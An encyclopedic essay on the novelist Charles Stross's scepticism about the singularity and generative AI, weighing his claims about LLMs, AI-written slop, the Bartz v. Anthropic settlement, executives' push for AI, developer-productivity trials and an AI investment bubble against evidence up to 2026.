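# Charles Stross on generative AI: the arguments of Charlie's Diary since 2022

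## From singularity novelist to AI sceptic

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives in Edinburgh and publishes the blog Charlie's Diary. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has become a persistent critic of generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. He believes the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals string words together plausibly without understanding them, and that the companies selling them depend on hype. He is an unlikely critic, because his novel *Accelerando* (2005) imagines machine intelligence leaving humanity behind.

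The programs in question are large language models (LLMs), which begin as huge sets of adjustable numbers. In training, software feeds the model a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next, and the software adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. The software repeats this across a large part of everything people have written. After "Edinburgh is the capital of", a trained model gives "Scotland" a high probability. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and people use the result to write, answer questions and run software tools.

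The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. People build a machine as capable as a person, that machine designs a better one, and the better one designs the next one faster. If each round takes less time than the last, machines could go from human level to far above it very quickly, which writers on the subject call a hard take-off. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 essay, and the blog post *Singularity, Schmingularity* traces its first full appearance in fiction to Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Others use the word more loosely. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) uses it for a break with history that comes when people tie their own intelligence and consciousness to machines. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now,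 like, in the singularity", as quoted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a reader's collection of excerpts.

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that a technology kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The singularity could pose such a risk because people might be unable to stop a machine far more capable than themselves if its goals conflicted with theirs. But many enthusiasts for the singularity expect it to go well, and some people who fear AI do not think the danger requires a sudden take-off.

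### The fiction

Stross worked as a journalist and technical writer as well as a novelist. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Stross, Charles* lists work for computer magazines, a first story in 1985 and a first professional publication in 1987. In a Mastodon post of 30 October, Stross (2026) credited good advice from authors such as John Brunner and Bob Shaw at one-day workshops in Northampton in the late 1980s. He has since won three Hugo awards for best novella. His Laundry Files series, about a secret British agency that fights supernatural horrors, ran for some 25 years. Stross (2026) announced the last book of the main sequence in *The Regicide Report*, a blog post with the same title as the novel.

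According to the Encyclopedia, Vinge's idea of the singularity influenced Stross's career more than anything else. *Singularity Sky* (2003) is set in a universe watched over by a vast AI called the Eschaton. *Accelerando* began as "Lobsters", a magazine story from June 2001 that became the first of the novel's nine parts. Hachette UK's page for *Accelerando* (2024) describes the book as a saga about several generations of a posthuman clan. In it, people copy minds into software, machines surpass their makers, and humanity's successors dismantle planets to build more computers. The Encyclopedia calls the novel science fiction's fullest attempt to show what a singularity would do to human life.

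*Rule 34* (2011) is a police novel set in near-future Scotland. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), a club member asked Stross which of his ideas had come true. His examples included the novel's "non-sentient AI taking an alarming role in human relationships", which he called "a very near-miss at predicting our LLM-riddled present". An author's judgment of his own foresight calls for some caution, and Stross misdated the book to 2009, though he also said that science fiction writers are entertainers who sometimes hit the target by accident. The novel's AI resembles LLMs in its social effect, but an essay from the summer of 2011 shows that his idea of how such a machine would work was quite unlike an LLM.

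### "Three arguments against the singularity"

Readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to Stross as if he believed in the singularity. In June 2011 he answered them with an essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, which CodeProject reproduces in full. He summarised his opinion by writing that Santa Claus doesn't exist. Since the early 1990s he had joined in the online discussions of the extropians, who looked to technology for unlimited lifespan and intelligence, but he denied being one of them.

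The long version is more cautious than the joke. Stross concedes that he cannot prove a hard take-off impossible and offers only guesses about likelihood. The three arguments concern machine intelligence, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), and the idea that our world is a simulation.

Stross begins with the machine route that Vinge had proposed, in which superintelligent AI would develop from human-equivalent AI. If the human-level stage is unlikely, so is everything beyond it. Stross thinks it is unlikely because human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted only because it helped primates survive. It came with sleep, laziness, moods and private motives, none of which is useful to a machine or to the people who paid for it to work. He argues that buyers want software that understands speech and hints, but don't want a self-driving car to argue with them about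 the destination.

Stross also saw ethical obstacles to developing conscious AI. If a program were conscious, switching it off might be murder, and evolving programs towards consciousness by trial and error might be genocide. He thought societies could well decide to restrict such work, as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

He also had an alternative design, which he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in *Rule 34*. It starts from the idea that consciousness is a mechanism by which a body models its own internal states. Brain damage can detach this mechanism from its usual object, so that some patients locate their identity in an external thing or believe that they are dead. An engineer might therefore be able to direct an AI's sense of self at the human it looks after, so that it would perceive that person's needs as its own. It might hurt the person by accident,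 but it would be no more likely to do so on purpose than you are to shoot yourself in the head. It would also have no separate self to improve. Stross therefore ended the essay by forecasting that we would be surrounded by machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and that there would be no take-off, hard or slow.

This argument about demand shows at most that sensible customers would not order a machine with a will of its own, and readers objected in the comments. One of them, Simon, said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one tomorrow regardless of the consequences. Another pointed out that Stross had dealt only with AI modelled on humans and had left open whether self-improving AI was possible in general. The Schroeder design has a further problem. It removes the selfish motive for self-improvement, but even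 a machine with no sense of self has a use for greater capability, because being more capable usually helps with whatever job it has.

The readers' objections look better now than they did in 2011. In an essay excerpted on oook.info, the writer Alberto Romero describes OpenAI and Anthropic as betting on coding agents that would automate AI research itself. Companies are therefore funding self-improvement, whether or not it produces a machine with its own motives. LLMs also became fluent in a way the essay does not consider, by learning from human writing without needing a working model of the brain. (A commenter in the same thread predicted that a conversational AI would be of little use unless it first spent a long time learning about the world.) Stross was more accurate about what people would want from the technology. He described machines that respond to ordinary language and to their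 users' needs, which is roughly what most customers now pay for.

Stross was more open to the possibility of uploading. He thought only a crude dualist, who believes mind and body are separate substances, could consider it obviously impossible. But a working upload would imply that there is no immortal soul behind the mind, and he expected believers to fight that implication harder than they fight abortion. One commenter under the essay argued that if there is a soul, uploading either leaves it behind or traps it in a box, and if there is none, the dead are gone. A religious commenter objected that Christianity has no basic problem with intelligent, self-aware beings that lack a soul.

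Stross worried more about the body than about theology. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that a human mind in a world of software would lumber about in its simulated body, like a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins, while native programs did everything faster and with less computation. Stross also cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, which holds that people have an inborn need for contact with other living things. He concludes that uploaded humans would keep drifting back to the real world or to good copies of it. This casts more doubt on whether uploading would be much use to anyone than on whether it will happen.

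The simulation argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will far outnumber the originals, and we are probably among the simulated. Stross cannot disprove this and doubts that anyone inside a simulation could, though he suspects that beings able to run one would find more interesting ancestors to simulate than us. The argument has little to do with his title, because a simulated world could contain a singularity as easily as a real one.

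He concluded that it is unwise to live as if any of these things will arrive within his lifetime. A reader then raised the existential risk from AI and asked where he would donate $100,000. Stross said that the sum was the wrong size. With $100, he would roll a die to choose among six good causes, including Amnesty International, the Edinburgh Dog and Cat Home and a round at the pub, none of which had to do with AI.

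### From doubt to scorn

Stross's scepticism therefore predates the arrival of chatbots. By 2011 he already regarded the singularity as material for stories. Since then his tone has changed, and later his fiction changed too. In "August update" (15 August 2025), he described *Ghost Engine*, a space opera he began in 2015, as an attack on "the sort of half-baked AI/mind uploading singularitarianism I explored in *Accelerando*". In the same sentence he criticised the "embryonic TESCREAL religion", using a critics' label for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism. His 2011 essay had treated these ideas as improbable but worth several pages of argument.

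Three months later, in "Things upcoming" (26 November 2025), Stross explained that the book needed a new setting with no general AI, no superintelligent AI, no uploading of minds into non-biological hardware and "above all no singularity". In it, humanity's descendants still reach the stars, using a single invented technology.

Leaving AI out of a book is weak evidence of Stross's opinion of it, because he denies being in the business of prediction. His reasons for going back to space opera were also mostly about politics and the market, because he thought that readers would want escape after the American election of November 2024. Uploading still interests him as a plot device, and a companion novel, *Starter Pack*, explores the politics of "lossy" uploading. His use of "half-baked" is better evidence of his opinion, because he applied it to ideas from his own best-known treatment of the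 subject.

### The posts on generative AI

Stross has set out his case against LLMs in scattered posts, and 2025 was a thin year for the blog. Cataracts in both eyes made reading and screen work exhausting, and surgery on one eye that summer left him waiting for new glasses. He put what working time he had into the two novels. He also found the near future too depressing to write about, as he said in May and again in September. Some of the record is on Mastodon instead. In date order, with two undated items at the end:

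- By 11 November 2023: Stross mocks technology billionaires who take dystopian novels for a road map, in a passage about a fictional "Torment Nexus" that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that day.
- 23 September 2025, "Interim update": Stross describes AI data centres as an investment bubble.
- 17 October 2025, "The pivot": Stross predicts that whatever use LLMs have will move to local models, which run on the user's own hardware.
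- 26 November 2025, "Things upcoming": Stross writes that an over-hyped AI bubble is propping up global stock markets.
- 9 December 2025, "Barnum's Law of CEOs": Stross offers a theory of why executives push LLMs on their staff.
- By 1 August 2026, "On the non-use of AI in my writing process": Stross finds no reason to credit LLMs with sentience, in a passage that oook.info excerpts.
- Undated: Stross refuses to open a ChatGPT account, in a post that drew a rebuttal on timboucher.ca.
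- Undated, on Mastodon: the profile of cstross, his account there, carries a mock instruction to ChatGPT to print a warning about the ethical use of AI.

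## Text without understanding: bullshit, slop and authors' rights

Stross explains most clearly what he thinks LLMs are in "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", a blog post from about 1 August 2026. In the passage that oook.info excerpts, he calls them "word-association mechanisms". He argues that they have no body and no way to connect the "text vectors" they work on (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model) with anything in the real world, so he sees no reason to credit them with sentience.

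Stross then explains why so many people see a mind behind a machine's text. Humans evolved in dangerous surroundings, where it helped to attribute whatever they noticed to something with intentions. If there are lion droppings about and the gazelles have stopped coming to the watering hole, it is wise to assume that lions are nearby. Stross thinks people treat language the same way and expect a mind behind any text they read. A machine that writes fluently will therefore seem to think whether or not it does, so its fluency is not evidence of thought.

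Stross cites ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, as a precedent. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and rephrased it as a question, so a user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. Nobody who has seen the program's rules could suspect it of thinking, yet users confided in it, which is good evidence that people will attribute a mind to a program that has none.

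The industry's vocabulary may strengthen the habit. A paper excerpted on oook.info coins the word "glosslighting" for the use of terms such as "hallucination" and "introspection", which have a narrow technical meaning but suggest a mind to everyone else. A company can profit from that suggestion and, when challenged, retreat to the technical meaning.

### Bodies, words and things

Stross's other premises are more open to dispute, though his premise about bodies has academic defenders. *Large Models of What?* (2024) draws on the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that language is a way of acting that no set of data could fully capture. In this view, language depends on embodiment, participation and "precariousness", which roughly means that a living speaker has something to lose. The paper argues that LLMs lack all three and that current designs probably rule them out. If so,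 a model does not use language as a person does, but how much it can do by other means remains an open question.

The weakest premise is that models have no way to connect words with things. Durt, Froese and Fuchs agree with Stross that fluent output is no sign of mental capacities, but their reason is that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which a model can learn from text. A model trained on everything people have written about lions has a great deal of second-hand information about them.

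"Word association" also describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. Alberto Romero, in his essay on oook.info, points out that code either compiles or doesn't, and a mathematical solution is either right or wrong. Developers can therefore reward a model for working code and correct solutions, so its output depends on more than what people tend to write. Romero adds that prose has no such clear signal, and he blames this for the models' fan-fiction manner and ungrounded metaphors.

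Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind partly agrees with Stross. According to Romero, Hassabis believes that language cannot be the basis of a machine as good as humans at everything, and that such a machine would need to model the world itself. But he still considers LLMs valuable, and perhaps necessary.

### Spam and bullshit

Stross was blunter in the Mastodon thread *LLMs are spam generators*, which dates from November 2025 or later, since one reply links to an article from that month. He wrote that LLMs exist to generate text human enough to pass a generic Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written replies. "But really, all they are is spam generators", he added, announcing that we had reached the "spamularity".

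A user called ViennaMike objected. He was told, in a reply that his next post treats as Stross's, that he was using code generators, which were "Not the same thing, frankly", and that he should stop generalising from his experience as a developer to a public "who only see magic talking box". ViennaMike replied that LLMs aren't great for writing but can help to organise, summarise, research and brainstorm. He was happy to argue about whether they do more good than harm, but thought the evidence ruled out the claim that they only produce spam.

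ViennaMike is right about that. The same general-purpose model can write a working program and a fraudulent email, so code generators and spam generators are two uses of one technology. The distinction is still useful, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute often has no quick way to check the answer. Stross's argument would have been stronger if he had limited it to this difference.

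Critics of LLMs often use the word "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In the Mastodon thread the word comes from another user, who hoped that people exposed to so much bullshit might become more critical. Stross comes closest to the idea in "Barnum's Law of CEOs" (9 December 2025), where he writes that an LLM "does not answer the question" but generates something that closely resembles the structure of an answer, a process he calls "autocomplete on steroids".

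Frankfurt's term "bullshit" doesn't quite fit Stross's view of LLMs, because indifference to the truth is an attitude and a machine with no mind has no attitudes. If Stross is right, the bullshitters are the people who publish the output without checking it.

### Truthfulness, ability and sentience

A machine that produces only the shape of an answer should produce a plausible falsehood as readily as it declines to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported far lower rates for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort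 and 4% for its sister model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Stross's description therefore fits one of the strongest public models fairly well. The low figure for Gemini 4 Argon shows that frequent guessing is not inherent to LLMs. Neither figure is an overall error rate, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess.

The evidence from 2026 is against Stross on what AI can do. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was also a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. OpenAI (2026) published both versions and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old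 question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of Claude's argument also passed computer proof checkers.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them from their training data. In another passage on oook.info, the economist Brad DeLong also calls LLMs "autocomplete on steroids" and goes further than Stross by adding that they "are not working a problem". That is hard to maintain about a model that has just solved a problem specialists had failed to solve for 35 years. "Autocomplete" may still describe how a model works, since it writes one fragment after another, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

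The two kinds of evidence are compatible. OpenAI makes both the public model that guesses so often and the models that proved the conjecture. In mathematics a checker can reject every wrong step, but no such checker exists for most factual questions.

Neither result is evidence for or against sentience, the capacity to feel. A pocket calculator is almost always right and a chess program can beat any human player, but few people believe that either has feelings. Stross's argument removes fluency as a reason to believe that a machine has a mind, which supports his cautious wording that he sees "no reason" to credit LLMs with one. To prove that they have none, he would need to show that only a body can support feeling, an idea he approached in his 2011 essay when he considered consciousness as a body's model of its own states.

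### Slop and "career poison"

The complaint about spam is almost literally true for working authors. Entangled Text's *Novelist traces AI-written fake fan mail to a scam compound* (2026) summarises a novelist's article in *The Guardian* about AI-written fan letters that arrive almost daily. The senders try to con authors out of a few hundred dollars by promising promotion, and the novelist traced one offer, from a supposed book club, to the Philippines. Entangled Text sells AI tools to writers, so it has little motive to exaggerate the problem.

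Slop, meaning machine-made text or images published in bulk with little human care, has also reached bookshops. The historian Laura Beers (2026) compares the large number of AI-written books with the output of the novel-writing machines in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Beers had written a book about the Labour politician Ellen Wilkinson, and at first assumed that Anthropic wanted it for its subject. It occurred to her only later that Claude might also be learning how she writes sentences.

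Stross refused to open a ChatGPT account because "their user database will be hacked, sooner or later", and because being seen using it was "potential career poison" for a novelist. The blogger Tim Boucher quotes the line without a date, but Stross must have written it after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The first prediction can hardly fail, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline. OpenAI reported that a bug in March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. In November 2025 the company disclosed that an attacker had taken names and email addresses of some of its customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. These incidents justify some caution about what to type into a chatbot, but neither was the user database break-in that Stross predicted.

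The second prediction has proved more accurate. The novelist John Scalzi's *Another Reason Not to Use "AI" For Your Writing* (31 July 2026) discussed a much-discussed debut novel that had lost its chance of publication and a film or television deal over AI. Author Media's *For Week Ending August 21, 2026* (2026) reported that Hachette had cancelled one author's book for AI use. In November an agent withdrew a romance novel from submission on suspicion of AI use. The case prompted Southard (2026), in *This is supposed to be hard*, to describe "heady and paranoid times for the literati".

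Those cases concern the text of a book, whereas Stross was talking about an author's reputation for using the tool at all. The closest match is in *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* (Miller, 2026), which describes a backlash against thirteen authors four years after they joined a little-known Google project.

But using AI doesn't always ruin a book's chances. The same Author Media bulletin reported that another author's book kept selling. A memoirist describes in Fortune (2026) writing a book with AI as a joke, in the hope of getting on the television show *Survivor*, and winning a 2026 IBPA Benjamin Franklin Award for it. Many readers complained that they felt scammed, however, and a first-time memoirist playing a prank has less to lose than a novelist with a loyal readership.

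The danger is probably greatest for beginners. Antipov (2026), in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл*, a Russian article on the two novelists' posts, argues that software that claims to detect machine-made text often makes mistakes. Southard considers one detector, Pangram, quite accurate, though not infallible. An established author, Antipov notes, can answer a false accusation by producing old books, drafts and revision histories, but a newcomer has no body of work from before ChatGPT. Stross, who has been publishing professionally since 1987, is safer than most of the writers he advises.

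Boucher confirms that people view writers who use AI negatively, and he finds that view stupid. He thinks an "alien intelligence" has landed on Earth and the people best suited to interrogate it are covering their eyes and ears. If creative and independent thinkers stay away, he argues, people with doctorates in mathematics, who understand human needs less well, will steer the technology. Stross would reject the description of LLMs as an intelligence, but a novelist can follow Boucher's advice and investigate them without accepting it, and might write about them better as a result.

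### The outline and the local model

By August 2026, according to Antipov, Stross had warned that a writer who uploads the plan of a book to ChatGPT or Claude may be supplying training data for the next model, which could then reproduce parts of the plot for somebody else. He does not report a case of this happening. Whether it could happen depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings. Even if the outline were used, it would be a tiny part of the training data, and models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears there many times. Still, an author with a valuable unpublished idea has little reason to take the risk.

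Stross would still accept a local model that analysed a finished manuscript, drew up a chronology of its scenes and mapped where each character's name appears. He compares it to a spelling checker, which finds things and leaves the decisions to the writer. It would also remove the worry about outlines, because nothing would leave the author's computer. He does not want to hand over the writing itself, because he writes fiction for the creative work. But he has put an LLM into the world of his new space opera, so he has not ignored the subject as completely as Boucher feared.

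Stross's larger complaint is about how developers get the text they use to train models. Bots that collect text from his blog periodically overload its old server. According to Antipov, Stross says developers take copyrighted books without consent and then sell tools that can compete with the books' writers, which he compares to selling stolen property back to its owner.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

An American court has examined part of that charge. In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for what they called "large-scale theft" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup split the case, ruling that training a model on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. In his view the models learned from books to "turn a hard corner and create something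 different".

He considered separately how Anthropic had obtained many of the books. The company had downloaded millions of copies from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and the ruling on training did not excuse it for keeping them in a permanent collection. Anthropic settled that claim before a trial on damages, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each.

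Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, explains in *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025) why fewer than 500,000 of some seven million pirated copies qualified for the settlement. Many were duplicates, and a book also needed a timely US copyright registration. The court gave its final approval in July 2026. In Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), one author complains of losing payment on three books because a publisher never registered them, while the same publisher collects half the money for two others.

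Few authors will receive the full $3,000. Writer Beware (2025) noted that the lawyers had asked for 25% of the fund. If they received that much, an author who splits the rest equally with a publisher would get a little under $1,200 a book, before expenses.

Stross did not bring the case. Writeo's *Two Sci-Fi Authors Just Explained, in Plain Terms*, on another site that sells writing software, calls him "one of the named plaintiffs" and lists a 3 August 2026 article in The Register among its sources, but the Authors Guild names the plaintiffs as Bartz, Graeber and Johnson. Antipov describes Stross as a participant in the settlement, which would make him a member of the class, one of thousands of authors whose claims it resolved.

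The outcome supports the first half of Stross's comparison with stolen property, since Anthropic did take books from pirate sites and paid a very large sum for doing so. Alsup rejected the second half, that selling a model trained on those books wrongs their authors again. His decision binds no other court and the settlement sets no precedent, so another judge may rule differently. For now, a company that buys a copy of each book has a much stronger defence than one that downloads pirated copies, and under this ruling it does not need the author's permission.

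Some authors wanted more than the settlement offered. The historian Dan Cohen, whose work it covers, doubts that money alone can compensate authors, because he suspects that most of them also want recognition and respect for their work. Six other authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, opted out and sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, the legal maximum for infringement is $150,000 a work. Authors who took the money gave up only their past claims over the pirated copies, and they can still sue if Claude's output infringes their books.

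## Why companies buy it: executives, the bubble and energy

Stross believes LLMs are unreliable, and in "Barnum's Law of CEOs" (9 December 2025) he offered an explanation for why so many companies insist on using them anyway. The title alludes to the showman P. T. Barnum and the saying that there's a sucker born every minute. Stross had noticed that senior executives were ordering everyone from programmers to managers to use AI, "Or Else". He admits that his theory of why they do so is speculation.

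It starts from what a chief executive does. In a well-run company the people closest to the work make most of the decisions. When two departments want the same money or staff, they take the dispute to their managers, and if the managers can't settle it, it climbs until it reaches the chief executive, who has to rule. Stross takes this picture of the boss as a tie-breaker from a management book that he attributes to Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. (He was probably thinking of Moore's colleague Andrew Grove, who wrote *High Output Management*.)

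Chief executives spend their days weighing arguments, and LLMs are very good at producing plausible ones, whether or not they understand them. Executives therefore see the software do well at the work they know best, mistake this for intelligence, and assume it would do equally well at everyone else's job. Employees who avoid it start to look lazy or backward to them. This mistake benefits the AI companies because chief executives also approve big purchases.

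A more ordinary explanation for the same behaviour is that executives read, summarise and draft a great deal of text, which LLMs help with, and wrongly assume that other people's jobs would benefit in the same way. Stross's theory requires a stronger claim, that senior managers are easier to fool than the people they manage. Testing that would mean showing both groups the same machine-written arguments and comparing their judgments, which neither of the two studies he cites did.

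### Sixteen programmers and 7,000 professionals

Stross writes that "we know that LLMs reduce programmer productivity", citing a randomised trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

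Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The experiment was careful, because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss and worked on code that mattered to them. It was also small, and the statistical uncertainty ranged from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. Programmers who know a million lines of code well have less to gain from an assistant than newcomers do. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same programmers. Stross's sentence includes neither caveat. The trial supports his suspicion that people overrate LLMs, but the people who overrated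 them here were programmers, which fits poorly with a theory that chief executives are especially susceptible.

His other source is an online survey that the personnel software company Dayforce commissioned in July and August 2025. It covered roughly 7,000 professionals in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand. It found that 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of other employees. These figures fit Barnum's Law and the more mundane explanation equally well, because they show only who uses AI, not why they use it or whether it helps.

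In programming, staff use AI about as much as Dayforce's executives do. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. Monthly use is a low threshold, and some of those developers were presumably required to use the tools.

"Workslop", AI-generated work that looks competent but doesn't advance the task, is better evidence for Stross's argument. Platformer reports a CNBC finding that at least 16% of it comes from managers, so some subordinates do spend their time repairing what their boss generated. But about 40% comes from peers.

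### METR changes its estimate

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and soon had trouble finding programmers willing to take part. An increasing share did not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR was offering $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

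In February, METR (2026) published the results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR called the data unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones with most to gain. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous analyst TFD (2026) reworked the figures and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

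Programmers who turn down paid work rather than give up a tool are not using it only because their bosses insist. They may be deceiving themselves, as the first group did in 2025, but if so, self-deception is not limited to management.

METR has tried other methods, with larger and less trustworthy results. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 sessions between seven METR staff and the coding agent Claude Code would have taken without help. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher considers a soft upper bound on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI. It asked about value as well as speed because AI leads people to take on extra jobs, such as building an interactive display for some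 data, that they would otherwise never have started. The typical answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to ClawdBytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026), but such answers are hard to take at face value after the first trial.

So nobody has a good figure for how much AI helps programmers. But Stross based his "we know" on one trial of tools from early 2025, and by February 2026 the group that ran it thought AI was probably speeding developers up.

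AI can help a worker without being able to replace her, so replacement has to be tested separately. The Remote Labor Index does this with real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges assess how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. An executive who expected AI to take over such work when Stross was writing "Barnum's Law" had very little evidence for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fails on more than half the projects, and someone has to find out which ones. But executives who bet on rapid improvement have turned out to be right, even if they were persuaded by a chatbot's charm.

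### "Dot-com 3.0"

Useful software can still be a terrible investment. Stross believes that AI is a bubble, in which investors put in far more than the business can earn back, and he has long compared it with the internet boom of the 1990s. In April 2024 he published "The Radiant Future! (Of 1995)". Rola (2024), who recommended the post on a mailing list for enthusiasts of old computers, described it as exploring the idea that the internet bubble had kept its promises instead of fleecing its investors. (Another subscriber gave up at a sentence accusing the promoters of a hidden political agenda.)

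Stross made the argument more specific in "Interim update" (23 September 2025), where he calls the AI boom "dot-com 3.0" and writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a clear path to profit. He thinks companies are selling the technology for unsuitable purposes to support Nvidia's share price, the commercial property market and demand for fossil fuels.

By "The pivot" (17 October 2025), Stross was expecting a collapse that would make 2000 and 2008 "look like storms in a teacup". In the same post he warns of a financial collapse if oil suddenly becomes worthless, and much later he calls AI data centres "one of those goddamn bubbles", so he does not say that AI alone would cause the collapse. He compares the data centres to the Bored Ape NFTs, cartoon collectibles that speculators traded in 2021. This is the weaker of his two comparisons, because people bought the apes mainly to resell them,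 whereas OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue for 2025 from customers who wanted to use its products. Banapana (2025), a personal blog, draws a better lesson from the dot-com years, that a technology can be real and valuable even while investors pay absurd prices for the first companies to sell it.

Stross was right about how much of the stock market depends on AI. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, Nvidia's market value rose from $0.4 trillion in 2022 to $5 trillion on 29 October 2025. Nvidia and six other technology companies then made up about 37% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms.

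He also had good reason to doubt OpenAI's finances. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025) reports the forecasts that OpenAI gave its shareholders. Revenue would rise to $30 billion in 2026 and double again in 2027, but costs would rise even faster, pushing losses above $40 billion by 2027. The company expected to make a small profit in 2030, once its computing costs had stopped growing.

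Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) uses OpenAI's accounts to put the cost of the data centres that answer customers' queries at about $8 billion. If that figure and the $13 billion of revenue cover the same year, OpenAI earns more from its customers than it spends on answering their queries, unlike Pets.com, a famous dot-com failure that sold its goods for less than it had paid for them. OpenAI's losses would then come from everything else, including the development of new models, which it can't stop without losing its customers to rivals that carry on.

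The shortfall across the industry is much larger. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital compared what companies were spending on AI equipment with the revenue they would need to justify it. Sequoia assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year in new AI revenue, and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion. That still left a shortfall of $500 billion.

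Some of the industry's apparent profits also come from the boom itself. When a start-up raises money at a higher valuation, accounting rules can oblige its existing investors to record the increase as income, though they have received no cash. According to an analysis quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia recorded $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter of 2026, enough to raise the earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12%. Alphabet and Amazon are major investors in Anthropic. If the start-ups' valuations fall, those gains become losses, and the shares of much larger companies fall too.

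Borrowing makes the danger worse. A September post on DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes the bank Goldman Sachs, which found that spending on AI had reduced companies' spare cash and forced them to raise more from lenders and shareholders. Most of the losers in 2000 were shareholders, and shareholders' losses largely stop with them. But lenders who lose money may fail or stop lending to everyone else, as banks did in 2008. So Stross's comparison with 2008 becomes more plausible as the debt grows.

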